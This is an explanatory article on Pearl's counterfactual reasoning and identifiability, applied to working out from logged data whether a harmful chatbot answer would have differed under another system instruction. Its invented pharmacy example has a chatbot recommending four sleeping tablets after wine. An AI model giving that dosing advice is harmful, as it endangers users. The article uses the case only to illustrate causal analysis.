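# Would the model have answered differently? Pearl's counterfactual procedure and the attribution of harmful AI outputs from logged data

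## Causal models and how a chatbot's answer comes about

Counterfactual attribution means judging whether something caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have occurred without it. Lawyers reason this way about injuries, and epidemiologists about disease. The computer scientist Judea Pearl began expressing such questions mathematically in the 1990s. Since 2024, several research groups have applied his approach to large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

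In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. The chain's software begins each session with one of two system instructions, which the customer does not see. The first (X=1) tells the chatbot to answer briefly and leave out warnings, and the second (X=0) tells it to refer every question about doses to a pharmacist. In a session under X=1, a customer asks how many sleeping tablets are safe after a bottle of wine, and the chatbot recommends four, a dangerous dose. The variable Y is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The chain's safety team wants to know whether the answer would have been harmless under X=0.

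### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. The noise term stands for everything that affects a variable and that the model leaves unexplained (Pearl's name for it is "exogenous variable"). A small model of the pharmacy's sessions has three equations, with Q for the customer's question:

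- X = f(U₁)
- Q = g(U₂)
- Y = h(X, Q, U₃)

U₁ stands for whatever led the software to load one instruction and not the other, U₂ for whatever led the customer to ask this question in these words, and U₃ for whatever can still vary in the answer once the instruction and the question are in place. The equations have a direction, so a different instruction can change the answer, but editing the answer afterwards does not change the instruction. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) also assumes in its formal definition that no variable feeds back into its own causes. Under that assumption, the values of the noise terms together determine every other variable, so all the chance in the model comes from the noise.

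The graph of a model shows only which variables enter which equations. It has an arrow from A to B wherever A appears in B's equation, which here gives X → Y ← Q. A dashed arrow with two heads joins two variables when their equations share a noise term or have correlated noise terms. Such an arrow marks a hidden common cause, an unrecorded factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The pharmacy's graph would have one if the software loaded X=1 for customers with a "health professional" flag and passed the flag to the chatbot without logging it, and the flag made frank answers about doses more likely.

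An intervention, written do(X=0), sets a variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. We replace X = f(U₁) with X = 0 and compute Y as before. The flag then no longer affects which instruction loads, though it still affects the answer.

### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual. The safety team could ask one of each.

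Association concerns how often answers are harmful in the logged sessions that ran under X=1. This is P(Y=1 | X=1), which the chain can estimate by counting. Intervention concerns how often answers would be harmful if the chain loaded X=0 in every session. This is P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), which the chain can estimate by assigning the two instructions at random for a week. The question about that evening's session is a counterfactual: given that it ran under X=1 and ended in harm, would it have ended in harm under X=0? The probability that it would is P(Yₓ₌₀=1 | X=1, Y=1), where Yₓ₌₀ is the value Y would have taken under do(X=0). Civil courts ask the same kind of question. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes their test as asking whether, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action.

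Associational, interventional and counterfactual quantities can differ widely within a single model. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe a drug to those who show it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Of the patients who take it, 74 percent survive, against 32 percent of those who do not. The high survival rate among those who take the drug mostly reflects the doctors' good choice of whom to treat. If everyone had to take it, 25 percent would survive, and if nobody took it, 40 percent would. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2 percent would have lived had they received it.

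The counterfactual concerns one session because its condition, X=1 and Y=1, carries information about that session's noise. U₃ had a value that turned this instruction and this question into a harmful answer. A trial draws fresh noise for every session. Suppose the chain's trial finds harmful answers in 3 percent of sessions under X=1 and 1 percent under X=0. That is a good reason to retire X=1, but it doesn't show whether the instruction mattered in this customer's session. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for language models in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Intervening on a model yields new outputs unrelated to the old one, whereas a counterfactual is about what would have happened at the moment of the original sampling. Pearl's procedure answers the counterfactual question by inferring the noise from what happened and reusing it with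 X changed.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) gives some idea of how much it can matter to use information from the original episode. It studied a language model that takes an operator's request in plain words, configures a 5G base station and reports on the network's performance. The network was an emulator, so the researchers could rerun it under an edited request with the same random seed and treat the result as the true counterfactual. They compared two ways of estimating that result. The first inferred the noise in the original episode and reused it in a simplified simulator, with average errors of 0.15 for throughput and 0.35 for delay. The second ran the whole system afresh under the edited request, with errors of 0.28 and 0.52. The second method did worse, even though it used the emulator itself, because it ignored the original episode.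 However, the simulator was built with the same software as the emulator, so the first method would probably be less accurate on a real network.

### From context to answer

In most fields where people ask causal questions, nobody can write down the true equations. A chatbot is unusual because its developer has the program. Beckers (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that an input literally causes a language model's output, by mechanisms that a causal model can describe.

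A language model processes text as tokens, which in English are usually between one character and one word long. It starts from the context, which is all the text and other input it is given: system instructions, earlier turns, memory, retrieved documents and the latest question. A neural network uses its weights, the many numbers adjusted in training, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A part of the software called the sampler then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. The software adds that token to the context, the network computes new probabilities, and so on until the sampler picks a special token that ends the answer. Because the probabilities at each step depend on the tokens already picked, one different token early on can change everything after it.

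Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has written "You can take" and the network now gives "one" a probability of 0.6, "four" 0.3 and "none" 0.1. Developers can change these probabilities with a few settings. The temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are, at 0.5 they sharpen to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near 0 the most probable token gets almost all the probability, and the model behaves almost deterministically. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes two other common settings, which cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their total probability passes p. With k=2, "none" drops out, and "four" rises from 0.3 to about 0.33.

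The simplest sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per possible token, each as long as that token's probability. "One" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.6, "four" the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9, and "none" the rest. The sampler draws a random number, and if it is 0.72, the chatbot writes "four". The number comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. In a causal model, 0.72 is the noise term for this token.

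The safety team's question is now which token 0.72 would have given under the other instruction. Suppose that X=0 changes the probabilities to 0.5 for "one", 0.1 for "four" and 0.4 for "none". With the pieces in the same order, 0.72 falls on "none", as does every other number that gave "four" under X=1. But a different sampler might put "four" at the start of the interval. It would produce each token as often as the first sampler under either instruction, yet a third of the numbers that give "four" under X=1 would give it again under X=0. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the exact sampling mechanism does not matter for questions of association and intervention but is essential for counterfactuals.

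The missing piece here is a coupling, a rule that pairs each outcome under one condition with an outcome under another when the noise is the same. Not knowing the coupling is a separate problem from having a hidden common cause. The pharmacy could log every common cause of the instruction and the answer and still not know what answer the same noise would have produced under X=0.

### Where the noise enters

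The sampler is the last link of a longer chain:

training data → weights → token probabilities → tokens → harmful or harmless answer

The context joins the chain at the token probabilities. Each link has its own equation, and noise can enter at several of them.

| Variable | Direct causes | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Training data, training program | Random starting weights, random order of the examples |
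| Context | System instruction, customer's question, memory, retrieved documents, tokens so far | Whatever led people and other software to supply these inputs |
| Token probabilities | Weights, context | Small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware or on different hardware |
| Next token | Token probabilities, sampler settings | The sampler's random numbers |
| Y (harmful or not) | The finished answer | None, if a fixed rule does the grading |

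An intervention on the instruction changes the context but not the weights, so training noise plays no part in its effect. An intervention on the training data affects the answer through the weights, so its effect depends on both training noise and the sampler's noise. It is therefore harder to determine whether the model would have answered differently with other training data than with another instruction, even for a company with complete records.

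Chatbots that use tools have another source of noise. If the pharmacy's chatbot looks up drug interactions in an outside database, its reply depends on the state of that database at that moment. In Farzaneh and colleagues' system, the agent's sampling noise is available because the agent's software generated it, but the environment's noise has to be inferred from what the environment returned.

### What a developer may hold

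A company that trains and runs its own model can in principle keep all the training records, weights, complete contexts, outputs, sampler settings and seeds. The pharmacy, which rents a model over the internet, has the prompts it sent, the answers it received and whatever else the provider chooses to return. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a documentation page whose examples date from the GPT-3.5 era, describes fairly generous access. A developer can request the log-probability of each output token and of a few likely alternatives, can set a seed, and receives a "system fingerprint" that changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. But the page describes the outputs only as "(mostly) deterministic", and Microsoft's *reproducible output* says that answers still vary fairly often even when the seed and the fingerprint both match.

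Some newer services let outsiders control and see less of how an answer is produced. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p setting the caller sends. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and these tokens become part of the context for the answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers cannot switch this reasoning off and that its text comes back empty by default. If the pharmacy used such a model with the default setting, its log would contain the visible answer but not the reasoning that preceded it.

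When records are missing, many causal models fit the ones that remain. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the available data and the stated assumptions. The definition includes assumptions because causal conclusions require more of them than statements about association do (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). The pharmacy can calculate how often harm occurred under X=1 from a log of instructions and answers alone. It cannot determine from that log whether this customer would have received a safe answer under X=0, even with a million more sessions of the same kind.

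## The three steps: abduction, action and prediction

The safety team's question has an exact answer once somebody has written down the complete model of the session, with every equation and the distribution of every noise term. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, and a companion paper, both from 1994, showed how to compute it. Pearl later included the method in his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), in the chapter *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals*. If e stands for the evidence, meaning everything the team observed about the case, the steps are:

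1. Abduction: update the distribution of the noise on the evidence, from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the changed equations, using the updated distribution P(u | e).

"Abduction" is a philosophers' word for reasoning back from an observation to whatever would explain it. An early statement of the steps, by Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), calls the last one "deduction" and also gives the calculation in a single line. For the pharmacy's session it reads:

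P(Yₓ₌₀=1 | X=1, Y=1) = Σᵤ Yₓ₌₀(u) · P(u | X=1, Y=1)

Here Yₓ₌₀(u) is the outcome, 0 or 1, that the changed equations give when the noise has the value u. The sum is therefore the total updated probability of the noise values that would have led to harm under X=0.

The action step defines "had the instruction been different" by replacing the equation for X, which changes only what X affects. Suppose the "health professional" flag decided which instruction loaded. Setting X=0 leaves the flag as it was, so Pearl's procedure excludes the inference that this customer would probably not have had the flag and so would have asked something else. Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, illustrate the rule with the Kennedy assassination. They accept the claim that the country would be better off if Kennedy were alive, since it concerns an effect of his being alive. They reject the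 claim that Oswald would then be alive too, because it depends on inferring backwards that nobody shot Kennedy in Dallas and that Jack Ruby had no reason to kill Oswald.

Most philosophers had analysed counterfactual sentences by asking what is true in the possible world closest to ours. Balke and Pearl objected that this approach did not specify how to measure closeness. In their version, the hypothetical world has the same noise as the actual one and differs only by the intervention and its consequences. This suits attribution because the safety team wants to know what the instruction caused, rather than what a different instruction would have indicated about the situation.

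### Recovering the noise exactly

The procedure is easiest to follow when the noise is simply added on. Suppose the number of words in the chatbot's answer, L, follows the equation

L = 200 − 120X + U

where U averages zero. One answer under X=1 ran to 95 words. Abduction solves 95 = 80 + U and finds U = 15, so something about this session made the answer 15 words longer than usual. Action sets X to 0. Prediction gives 200 + 15 = 215 words. Without abduction, the team would have guessed 200, the average under X=0.

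Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, work through a case with more than one equation. The time a student spends in an after-school programme (X) affects homework (H), and both affect the exam score (Y):

- H = 0.5X + U_H
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

All three variables are measured in standard deviations from the average. A student called Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, and we want to know what he would have scored with twice the homework. Abduction gives U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. The action step sets H to 2, and prediction then gives a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. Joe's time in the programme, X, stays at 0.5 because homework does not affect it. The prediction does not use his homework noise, U_H, because the action step removed the only equation that contained it.

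Abduction recovers the noise exactly in these examples because each equation has only one solution for its noise term. With a yes-or-no outcome, however, many noise values can produce the same harmful answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) makes the same point about the noise behind a single token. In such cases abduction yields a distribution over the possible noise values.

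### Four kinds of session

The customer's question and the noise U₃ may have any number of components. To judge whether the instruction mattered, the team only needs to know which outcome the question and noise would produce under each instruction. With two instructions and two outcomes, there are four possible response patterns. Balke and Pearl therefore replace the noise with a variable that has one value for each pattern.

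The table below shows how sessions divide for a hypothetical chatbot that is riskier than the one in the trial above. The software picks the instruction at random, so both instructions get the same mix of sessions.

| Kind of session | Under X=1 | Under X=0 | Share of all sessions | Share given X=1 and Y=1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful either way | Harmful | Harmful | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful only with X=1 | Harmful | Harmless | 9% | 90% |
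| Harmful only with X=0 | Harmless | Harmful | 1% | 0% |
| Never harmful | Harmless | Harmless | 89% | 0% |

Harm occurs in 1 + 9 = 10 percent of sessions under X=1 and in 1 + 1 = 2 percent under X=0.

The customer's session ran under X=1 and ended in harm, so abduction rules out the two kinds of session that are harmless under X=1. The remaining two kinds made up 10 percent of all sessions. The updated probability is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 that the session is harmful either way and 0.09/0.10 = 0.9 that it is harmful only with X=1. Action replaces the equation for the instruction with X=0. Prediction then uses the "Under X=0" column, which shows harm for the first kind and no harm for the second. The probability that the harm would not have occurred is therefore 0.9.

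In this model the customer's session belongs to one of the four kinds, and the 0.9 reflects only the team's uncertainty about which. Further evidence can change this probability. Suppose every session of the "harmful either way" kind involves a customer who claims to be a nurse. If the log shows that this customer made no such claim, abduction rules out that kind too, and the probability rises from 0.9 to 1. The team should use everything it recorded about the session as evidence, not only X and Y.

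### Leaving out abduction

If the team skips abduction and uses the original shares, it finds that only 2 percent of sessions are harmful under X=0 and concludes that the harm would have been absent with probability 0.98. This is the correct probability that a new session under X=0 will be harmless. But the 0.98 includes a 0.89 share of sessions that are never harmful, and this session cannot be one of them. Its harmful answer is evidence that something about the question or the noise made harm more likely. Among sessions like this one, 10 percent would be harmful under X=0, five times the overall rate.

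The two figures are consistent. Under X=1, 10 percent of sessions end in harm, and each of these would also have been harmful under X=0 with probability 0.1. For the other 90 percent, that probability is 1/90. The weighted average is 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 1/90 = 0.02, the overall harm rate under X=0. Pona and colleagues require any well-defined method to give counterfactual answers that, averaged over all cases, reproduce the effect of the intervention on the population.

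Skipping abduction can cause much larger errors. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) imagines a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, with a separate fair coin deciding whether each is present. Lighting a match causes a fire half the time. Suppose we learn only that there was no fire. Three equally likely combinations remain (neither, oxygen alone, match alone), so lighting a match would have caused a fire with probability 1/3. If a single coin decides both, the absence of fire proves that there was no oxygen, and the probability is 0. In a trial, lighting a match would cause a fire half the time under either setup.

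The answer also depends heavily on the evidence. Pearl presents 1/3 as the probability given that there was no fire and the match was unlit. With independent coins, that evidence would bring the answer back to 1/2, because an unlit match is enough to explain the absence of fire and doesn't change the probability that oxygen was present.

Another of Pearl's examples is a game in which a player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. Either guess wins half the time, so a trial would show no difference between them. Yet a player who guessed heads and won can be certain that guessing tails would have lost. Similarly, two system instructions could have identical harm rates even though every session that was harmful under one would have been harmless under the other.

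### The twin network

Abduction has to come before action, because the evidence X=1 is impossible in a model where X is always 0. The team also can't use P(Y=1 | do(X=0), Y=1), which is always 1 because the same Y is both the evidence and the outcome. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe the same problem for a driver who spent an hour on a surface street and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. The driver needs one variable for the actual time and another for the hypothetical time.

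Balke and Pearl's twin network provides both. It contains the model twice, once for the actual world and once for the hypothetical one, and connects both copies to the same noise. With stars for the hypothetical world, and with the customer's question left out, the pharmacy's twin network is:

X=1 → Y=1 ← U₃ → Y* ← X*=0

The team enters the evidence on the left, cuts any arrows that lead into X*, sets X* to 0 and computes the probability that Y* is 1. Evidence about the actual answer informs the hypothetical one through U₃. The counterfactual is now an ordinary conditional probability in a larger model. Y and Y* are both 1 only in sessions that are harmful either way, so the probability of harm under X=0 is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, as before.

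Abduction is the most computationally intensive of the three steps, according to *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), because it works backwards from outcomes to noise. The noise terms also typically become dependent on each other during abduction. In Pearl's fire example with two coins, oxygen and match start out independent. Once we know there was no fire, learning that oxygen was present tells us that nobody lit a match. In larger models, the team can use the twin network to avoid storing the updated noise distribution.

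*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) points out that the twin network contains duplicate variables. The customer's question does not depend on the instruction, so its two copies are the same variable, and a reader who misses this can misjudge which variables in the graph are independent. The paper's algorithm merges such copies. It also handles questions about more than two worlds by adding copies of the model with the same noise.

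Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, object that a twin network doubles the size of a program in ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic. Their alternative rewrites a single copy of the program and cut computing time by about 35 percent in their experiments. They also object that the twin network needs untestable independence assumptions across worlds. These assumptions are untestable because nobody can observe the same session under both instructions, but a model with independent noise terms already makes assumptions of this kind, even without a twin network.

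### What the procedure takes as given

The 0.9 depends on the shares in the table, which the procedure does not supply. Pearl says that counterfactuals require both the equations and the noise distribution, but that the effects of interventions may still be computable if either is missing. Shpitser and Pearl concede that complete knowledge of a model is unrealistic to expect in practice.

A different equation can change the answer even when the steps and the evidence stay the same. Suppose the noise multiplies the length of the chatbot's answers instead of adding to it:

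L = (200 − 120X) × U

where U now averages 1. The 95-word answer gives U = 95/80, or about 1.19, and the predicted length under X=0 is about 238 words instead of 215. Ordinary logs would help the team choose between these two equations. If the noise multiplies, lengths vary more under X=0 than under X=1, and if it adds, they vary equally.

Logs are less helpful when the outcome is yes or no. Balke and Pearl give the example of Bob, who goes to 90 percent of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90 percent of those she misses. One evening neither of them is there. The probability that Bob would have come if Ann had depends on why he misses parties she attends. If he misses them only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability is 90 percent. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and on those days does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100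 percent, because an angry Bob would have gone to the party without her.

A causal Bayesian network has arrows like those of a structural causal model, but for each variable it gives only a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Bob's two percentages are such a table. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) states that the three steps are correct for models with equations. It adds that Pearl's *Causality* also claims they work for causal Bayesian networks, and that Beckers has shown this claim to be wrong. The distinction matters for chatbots because a language model without its sampler also gives only probabilities.

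Similarly, the pharmacy could learn the two harm rates, 10 and 2 percent, from a randomised trial, but not the shares of its four kinds of session, because other shares would produce the same rates.

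## When data can settle a counterfactual

Mix A in the table below is the pharmacy's mix of sessions from the worked example. Mixes B and C are two alternatives.

| Kind of session | Mix A | Mix B | Mix C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful either way | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful only with X=1 | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Harmful only with X=0 | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Never harmful | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Probability that the customer's harm would have been absent under X=0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

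All three mixes produce harm rates of 10 and 2 percent, so a randomised trial cannot distinguish them. But they differ in what would have happened to this customer under X=0. In mix C the answer would certainly have been harmless, while in mix B there would still have been a one in five chance of a dangerous answer.

Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain the problem by counting unknowns and equations. The four shares must add up to 100 percent, which leaves three unknowns, but the two harm rates supply only two equations. If a is the share of sessions that are harmful either way, the other three shares are 0.10 − a, 0.02 − a and 0.88 + a. The probability the team wants is 1 − a/0.10, but the trial would give the same results for any possible value of a.

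Their own example is more extreme. If harm occurs in half of all sessions under either instruction, the data fit a mix in which a different instruction would never have changed the outcome. They fit equally well a mix in which it always would have, as in the game of guessing a coin toss. (The paper's main result is that a quantum version of such a system would supply the missing third equation. No number of ordinary queries can.)

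The formal definition of identifiability starts from all the models that satisfy the stated assumptions, for instance all those with the graph X → Y. A quantity Q is identifiable from a kind of data if, for any two of these models M₁ and M₂:

M₁ and M₂ imply the same data ⟹ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

"Data" here means the exact probabilities that an unlimited sample would reveal, so if Q isn't identifiable, a larger sample won't make it so. To prove that Q isn't identifiable, it is enough to find two models, such as mixes B and C, that imply the same probabilities but different values of Q.

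The software picks the instruction at random, so none of the three mixes involves a hidden common cause. The team lacks only the coupling, which here is determined by the single number a.

### Why this is the normal case

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that data on one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never determine everything on the next. Associations almost never determine all the effects of interventions, and the effects of interventions almost never determine all counterfactuals. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist but form a set of measure zero, so the chance of picking one at random is zero.

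The pharmacy's case would be an exception if no session were ever harmful under X=0. Then a would have to be 0, and the team could be certain that the customer would not have been harmed under X=0. If the true rate of harm under X=0 were one in a million, a could again take more than one value, though the range of possible answers would be tiny. The theorem does not concern the size of that range.

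*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of this result that uses topology instead of probability. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a negligibly thin one. Hypotheses that data can verify correspond to open sets of models, and a meager set contains no nonempty open set, so data cannot confirm that a particular system is an exception. In the pharmacy's case, no finite trial could show that the true harm rate under X=0 is exactly zero.

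### The ID* and IDC* algorithms

Experiments can settle some counterfactual questions, which the hierarchy theorem allows. Shpitser and Pearl found a way to recognise these questions from the graph. Their ID* algorithm handles the probability of a combination of events in several worlds, and IDC* handles conditional probabilities. Both require the graph and the result of every possible experiment on its variables. Each algorithm either returns a formula that uses only those results or reports failure.

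The question about the customer's session, P(Yₓ₌₀=1 | X=1, Y=1), is conditional, so the team would start with IDC*:

1. Check that the evidence is possible. X=1 and Y=1 occurred together, so it is.
2. Build the counterfactual graph. This is the twin network with duplicate variables merged. Two copies are duplicates when they have the same equation, the same noise and the same values for their causes. Y and Y* stay separate because their equations receive different instructions.
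3. Turn evidence into interventions where possible. IDC* may do this with an observed variable if deleting the arrows that leave it makes it independent of the hypothetical outcome. X passes this test, since the software picked it at random, but replacing the observation X=1 with do(X=1) still leaves X at 1 in the actual world. Y does not pass, because it shares U₃ with Y*.
4. Pass the remaining combination of events to ID*, which splits the graph into parts that share noise. Two variables belong to the same part if a chain of shared noise terms connects them. X is a part by itself, and Y and Y* together form another.
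5. Look for conflicts inside each part. If a part needs every variable at only one value, some experiment gives its probability, and the algorithm combines the probabilities of the parts. If a part needs the same variable at two values, the algorithm fails. Here Y needs X=1 and Y* needs X=0, so it fails.

Shpitser and Pearl proved that the algorithms are complete, which means that when they fail, no other method can answer the question from the same graph and experiments. In every such case, there are two models with that graph that predict the same experimental results but give different answers to the question. The pharmacy's case is the simplest one in their proof. If X is a direct cause of Y, no set of experiments identifies how often Y would take one given value under X=1 and another given value under X=0.

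The same conflict can arise between two different outcomes. Suppose one coin toss influences both whether the chatbot names a dose and whether it sounds confident. In one model, the coin alone decides, and both features appear on heads. In another, both appear on heads under X=0 and on tails under X=1. In both models, every experiment would show the two features together in half the sessions and neither in the rest. But the models differ on whether the chatbot would have sounded confident under X=1 in the sessions where it would have named a dose under X=0. In the first model it always would have, and in the second it never would have. Shpitser and Pearl use pairs of models like this one in their proof.

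A hidden common cause does not always make a counterfactual unanswerable. In a simplified version of an example from the same paper, a patient took dose x′ of a drug, and we want to know the chance of an outcome y had the dose been x. An unrecorded factor influences both the dose and the outcome. But the drug affects the outcome only through an intermediate symptom, W. The actual dose and the hypothetical outcome share noise and form one part of the graph, which contains only the dose x′. The symptom forms another part, which contains only the dose x. There is no conflict, and the answer is

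P(Yₓ=y | X=x′) = Σ_w P(Y=y | X=x′, do(W=w)) · P(W=w | do(X=x))

One experiment shows how often each level of the symptom occurs at dose x. Another sets the symptom directly and records the outcome in patients who had taken dose x′.

Tikka (2022), in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*, provides software for both algorithms and works through the original example. If the drug also affects the outcome directly, the part with the actual dose and the hypothetical outcome needs both x′ and x, so ID* fails. Tikka also points out that the 2007 algorithm omits a step. Before looking for conflicts, it has to drop interventions that no longer affect anything in the part, or it may report a failure where there is none.

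### A question about all sessions with the instruction

The safety team could instead ask how often harm would have occurred under X=0 among all sessions that ran under X=1. This is P(Yₓ₌₀=1 | X=1), which differs from the customer's question only by omitting the evidence Y=1. Without that evidence, the actual answer Y drops out of the counterfactual graph, which removes the conflict. If the software picks the instruction at random, the result is the harm rate under X=0, which is 2 percent in all three mixes.

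The question has an answer even if the unlogged "health professional" flag influenced both the instruction and the answer. Shpitser and Pearl mention a "simple algebraic trick" for causes with two values. The harm rate under do(X=0) is an average over the sessions that ran under X=0 anyway and those that ran under X=1:

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = P(X=0) · P(Y=1 | X=0) + P(X=1) · P(Yₓ₌₀=1 | X=1)

A trial supplies the left side, and ordinary logs supply everything on the right except the last factor. Suppose the trial gives 2 percent, 40 percent of logged sessions ran under X=1, and 0.5 percent of the logged sessions under X=0 were harmful. The last factor is then (0.02 − 0.6 × 0.005)/0.4, or 4.25 percent. This method does not work with three or more instructions, because the equation then has more than one unknown. ID* would not find this answer, because it uses only the graph and not the number of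 values X can take.

If the logs also show harm in 12 percent of the sessions under X=1, the chain would have had about 78 fewer harmful answers per thousand such sessions under X=0. That may be all it needs to estimate the total damage or decide whether to retire X=1. But 78 is a net figure. The chain can't tell from it which of the 120 harmful answers would have been harmless under X=0. It can't even tell how many, because X=0 might have made some harmless answers harmful.

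### Partial data and nested questions

Few companies have run every possible experiment. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an algorithm that works with whatever combination of logs and experiments is available. This algorithm is also complete, meaning that if it finds no formula, those data and that graph are not enough to determine the answer.

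Their algorithm also handles nested counterfactuals, in which a variable takes the value it would have had in a different hypothetical world. The paper's example is how much exercise prevents cardiovascular disease through means other than improving cholesterol. Isolating this effect means changing the level of exercise but keeping cholesterol where it would have been without the change.

The pharmacy might have a similar question if the instruction also influenced which documents the chatbot retrieved. How often would harm occur if the chatbot read instruction X=0 but received the documents it would have retrieved under X=1? Write Y(0, d) for the outcome with X=0 and documents d, and D(1) for the documents retrieved under X=1. Correa and colleagues' unnesting theorem turns the nested question into a sum of ordinary counterfactuals:

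P(Y(0, D(1)) = 1) = Σ_d P(Y(0, d) = 1 and D(1) = d)

Each term contains two values of X, but experiments can still settle the question in some cases. If the retrieval and the answer share no noise, they belong to different parts of the graph, and each part involves only one value of X. Each term is then the harm rate under do(X=0, D=d) multiplied by the probability of retrieving d under do(X=1). If some unlogged factor affected both the retrieval and the answer, a single part would involve both values, and experiments could not settle the question.

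### Experiments that sample a counterfactual

Experiments can sample from some counterfactual distributions, though researchers have commonly assumed that this is impossible. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) notes that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described an exception in 2015, and works out which other counterfactuals an experiment can sample, calling them realizable. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) explains that some systems allow different mechanisms to receive different versions of the same input in a single case.

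The pharmacy's software is such a system. It could work out which instruction it would normally load, log that choice, and then load an instruction at random. The outcomes of sessions where the normal choice was X=1 and the random choice was X=0 would be direct samples from P(Yₓ₌₀=1 | X=1). This method needs no algebra and works with any number of instructions. The software could also give X=1 to the retrieval program and X=0 to the chatbot to sample the nested counterfactual about documents.

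The question about the customer's own session is different because answering it requires the same chatbot to process both instructions with the same noise. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) separates experiments that can be run from quantities that can only be assumed. It puts the joint probability of the outcomes under two treatments in the second group. However, its analysis treats both treatments as happening in a single run, while software with saved noise can run twice, once with each instruction.

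### Additive noise

A graph does not specify the form of the equations, but assumptions about their form can supply the coupling. Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments identify every counterfactual in a linear model. Additive noise is a weaker assumption, under which the outcome can be any function of its causes plus a noise term independent of them.

The earlier prediction of 215 words for a 95-word answer added the difference between the average lengths under the two instructions to the observed length, so the only other data it needed were those two averages. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this is the only rule that is exact in every additive system. The rule works even if the noise has many components that can't be recovered individually, because only their combined contribution matters.

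The rule also requires the right graph. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, point out that models with additive noise but different arrows can produce the same data and still give different answers about what would have happened to an individual. Their method averages over the plausible graphs. The pharmacy can be sure of at least one arrow, since its software loads the instruction before the chatbot answers.

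Data can refute additive noise, by showing that lengths vary more under one instruction than under the other, but they cannot confirm it. Suppose that U is symmetric around zero and that the true equations are

- L = 80 + U under X=1
- L = 200 − U under X=0

In the mirrored equations, whatever makes an answer longer under one instruction makes it shorter by the same amount under the other. These equations imply the same distribution of lengths under each instruction as the additive model, but the 95-word answer would have had 185 words under X=0, not 215. If the mirrored equations are true, the additive rule is off by 2U every time, so its average squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed answer and guessing 200.

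### Invertible mechanisms

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies a broader class of equations. An equation is bijective, or invertible in its noise, if for every setting of the causes, each possible outcome comes from exactly one noise value. Both earlier equations for answer length, the one that adds noise and the one that multiplies by it, belong to this class.

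Invertibility alone is not enough, since the mirrored equations are invertible too. For an outcome that is a single number, the paper proves identifiability from ordinary logs under two further conditions:

- The noise is independent of the causes, which rules out a hidden common cause.
- The outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, whatever the values of the causes. This supplies the coupling.

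Under these conditions, every case keeps its rank when X changes. An answer longer than 80 percent of answers under X=1 would also have been longer than 80 percent of answers under X=0. The team could read the counterfactual length off the logs without knowing whether the noise adds or multiplies. But the team cannot confirm from logs that ranks stay the same, because the mirrored equations reverse every rank and produce the same data.

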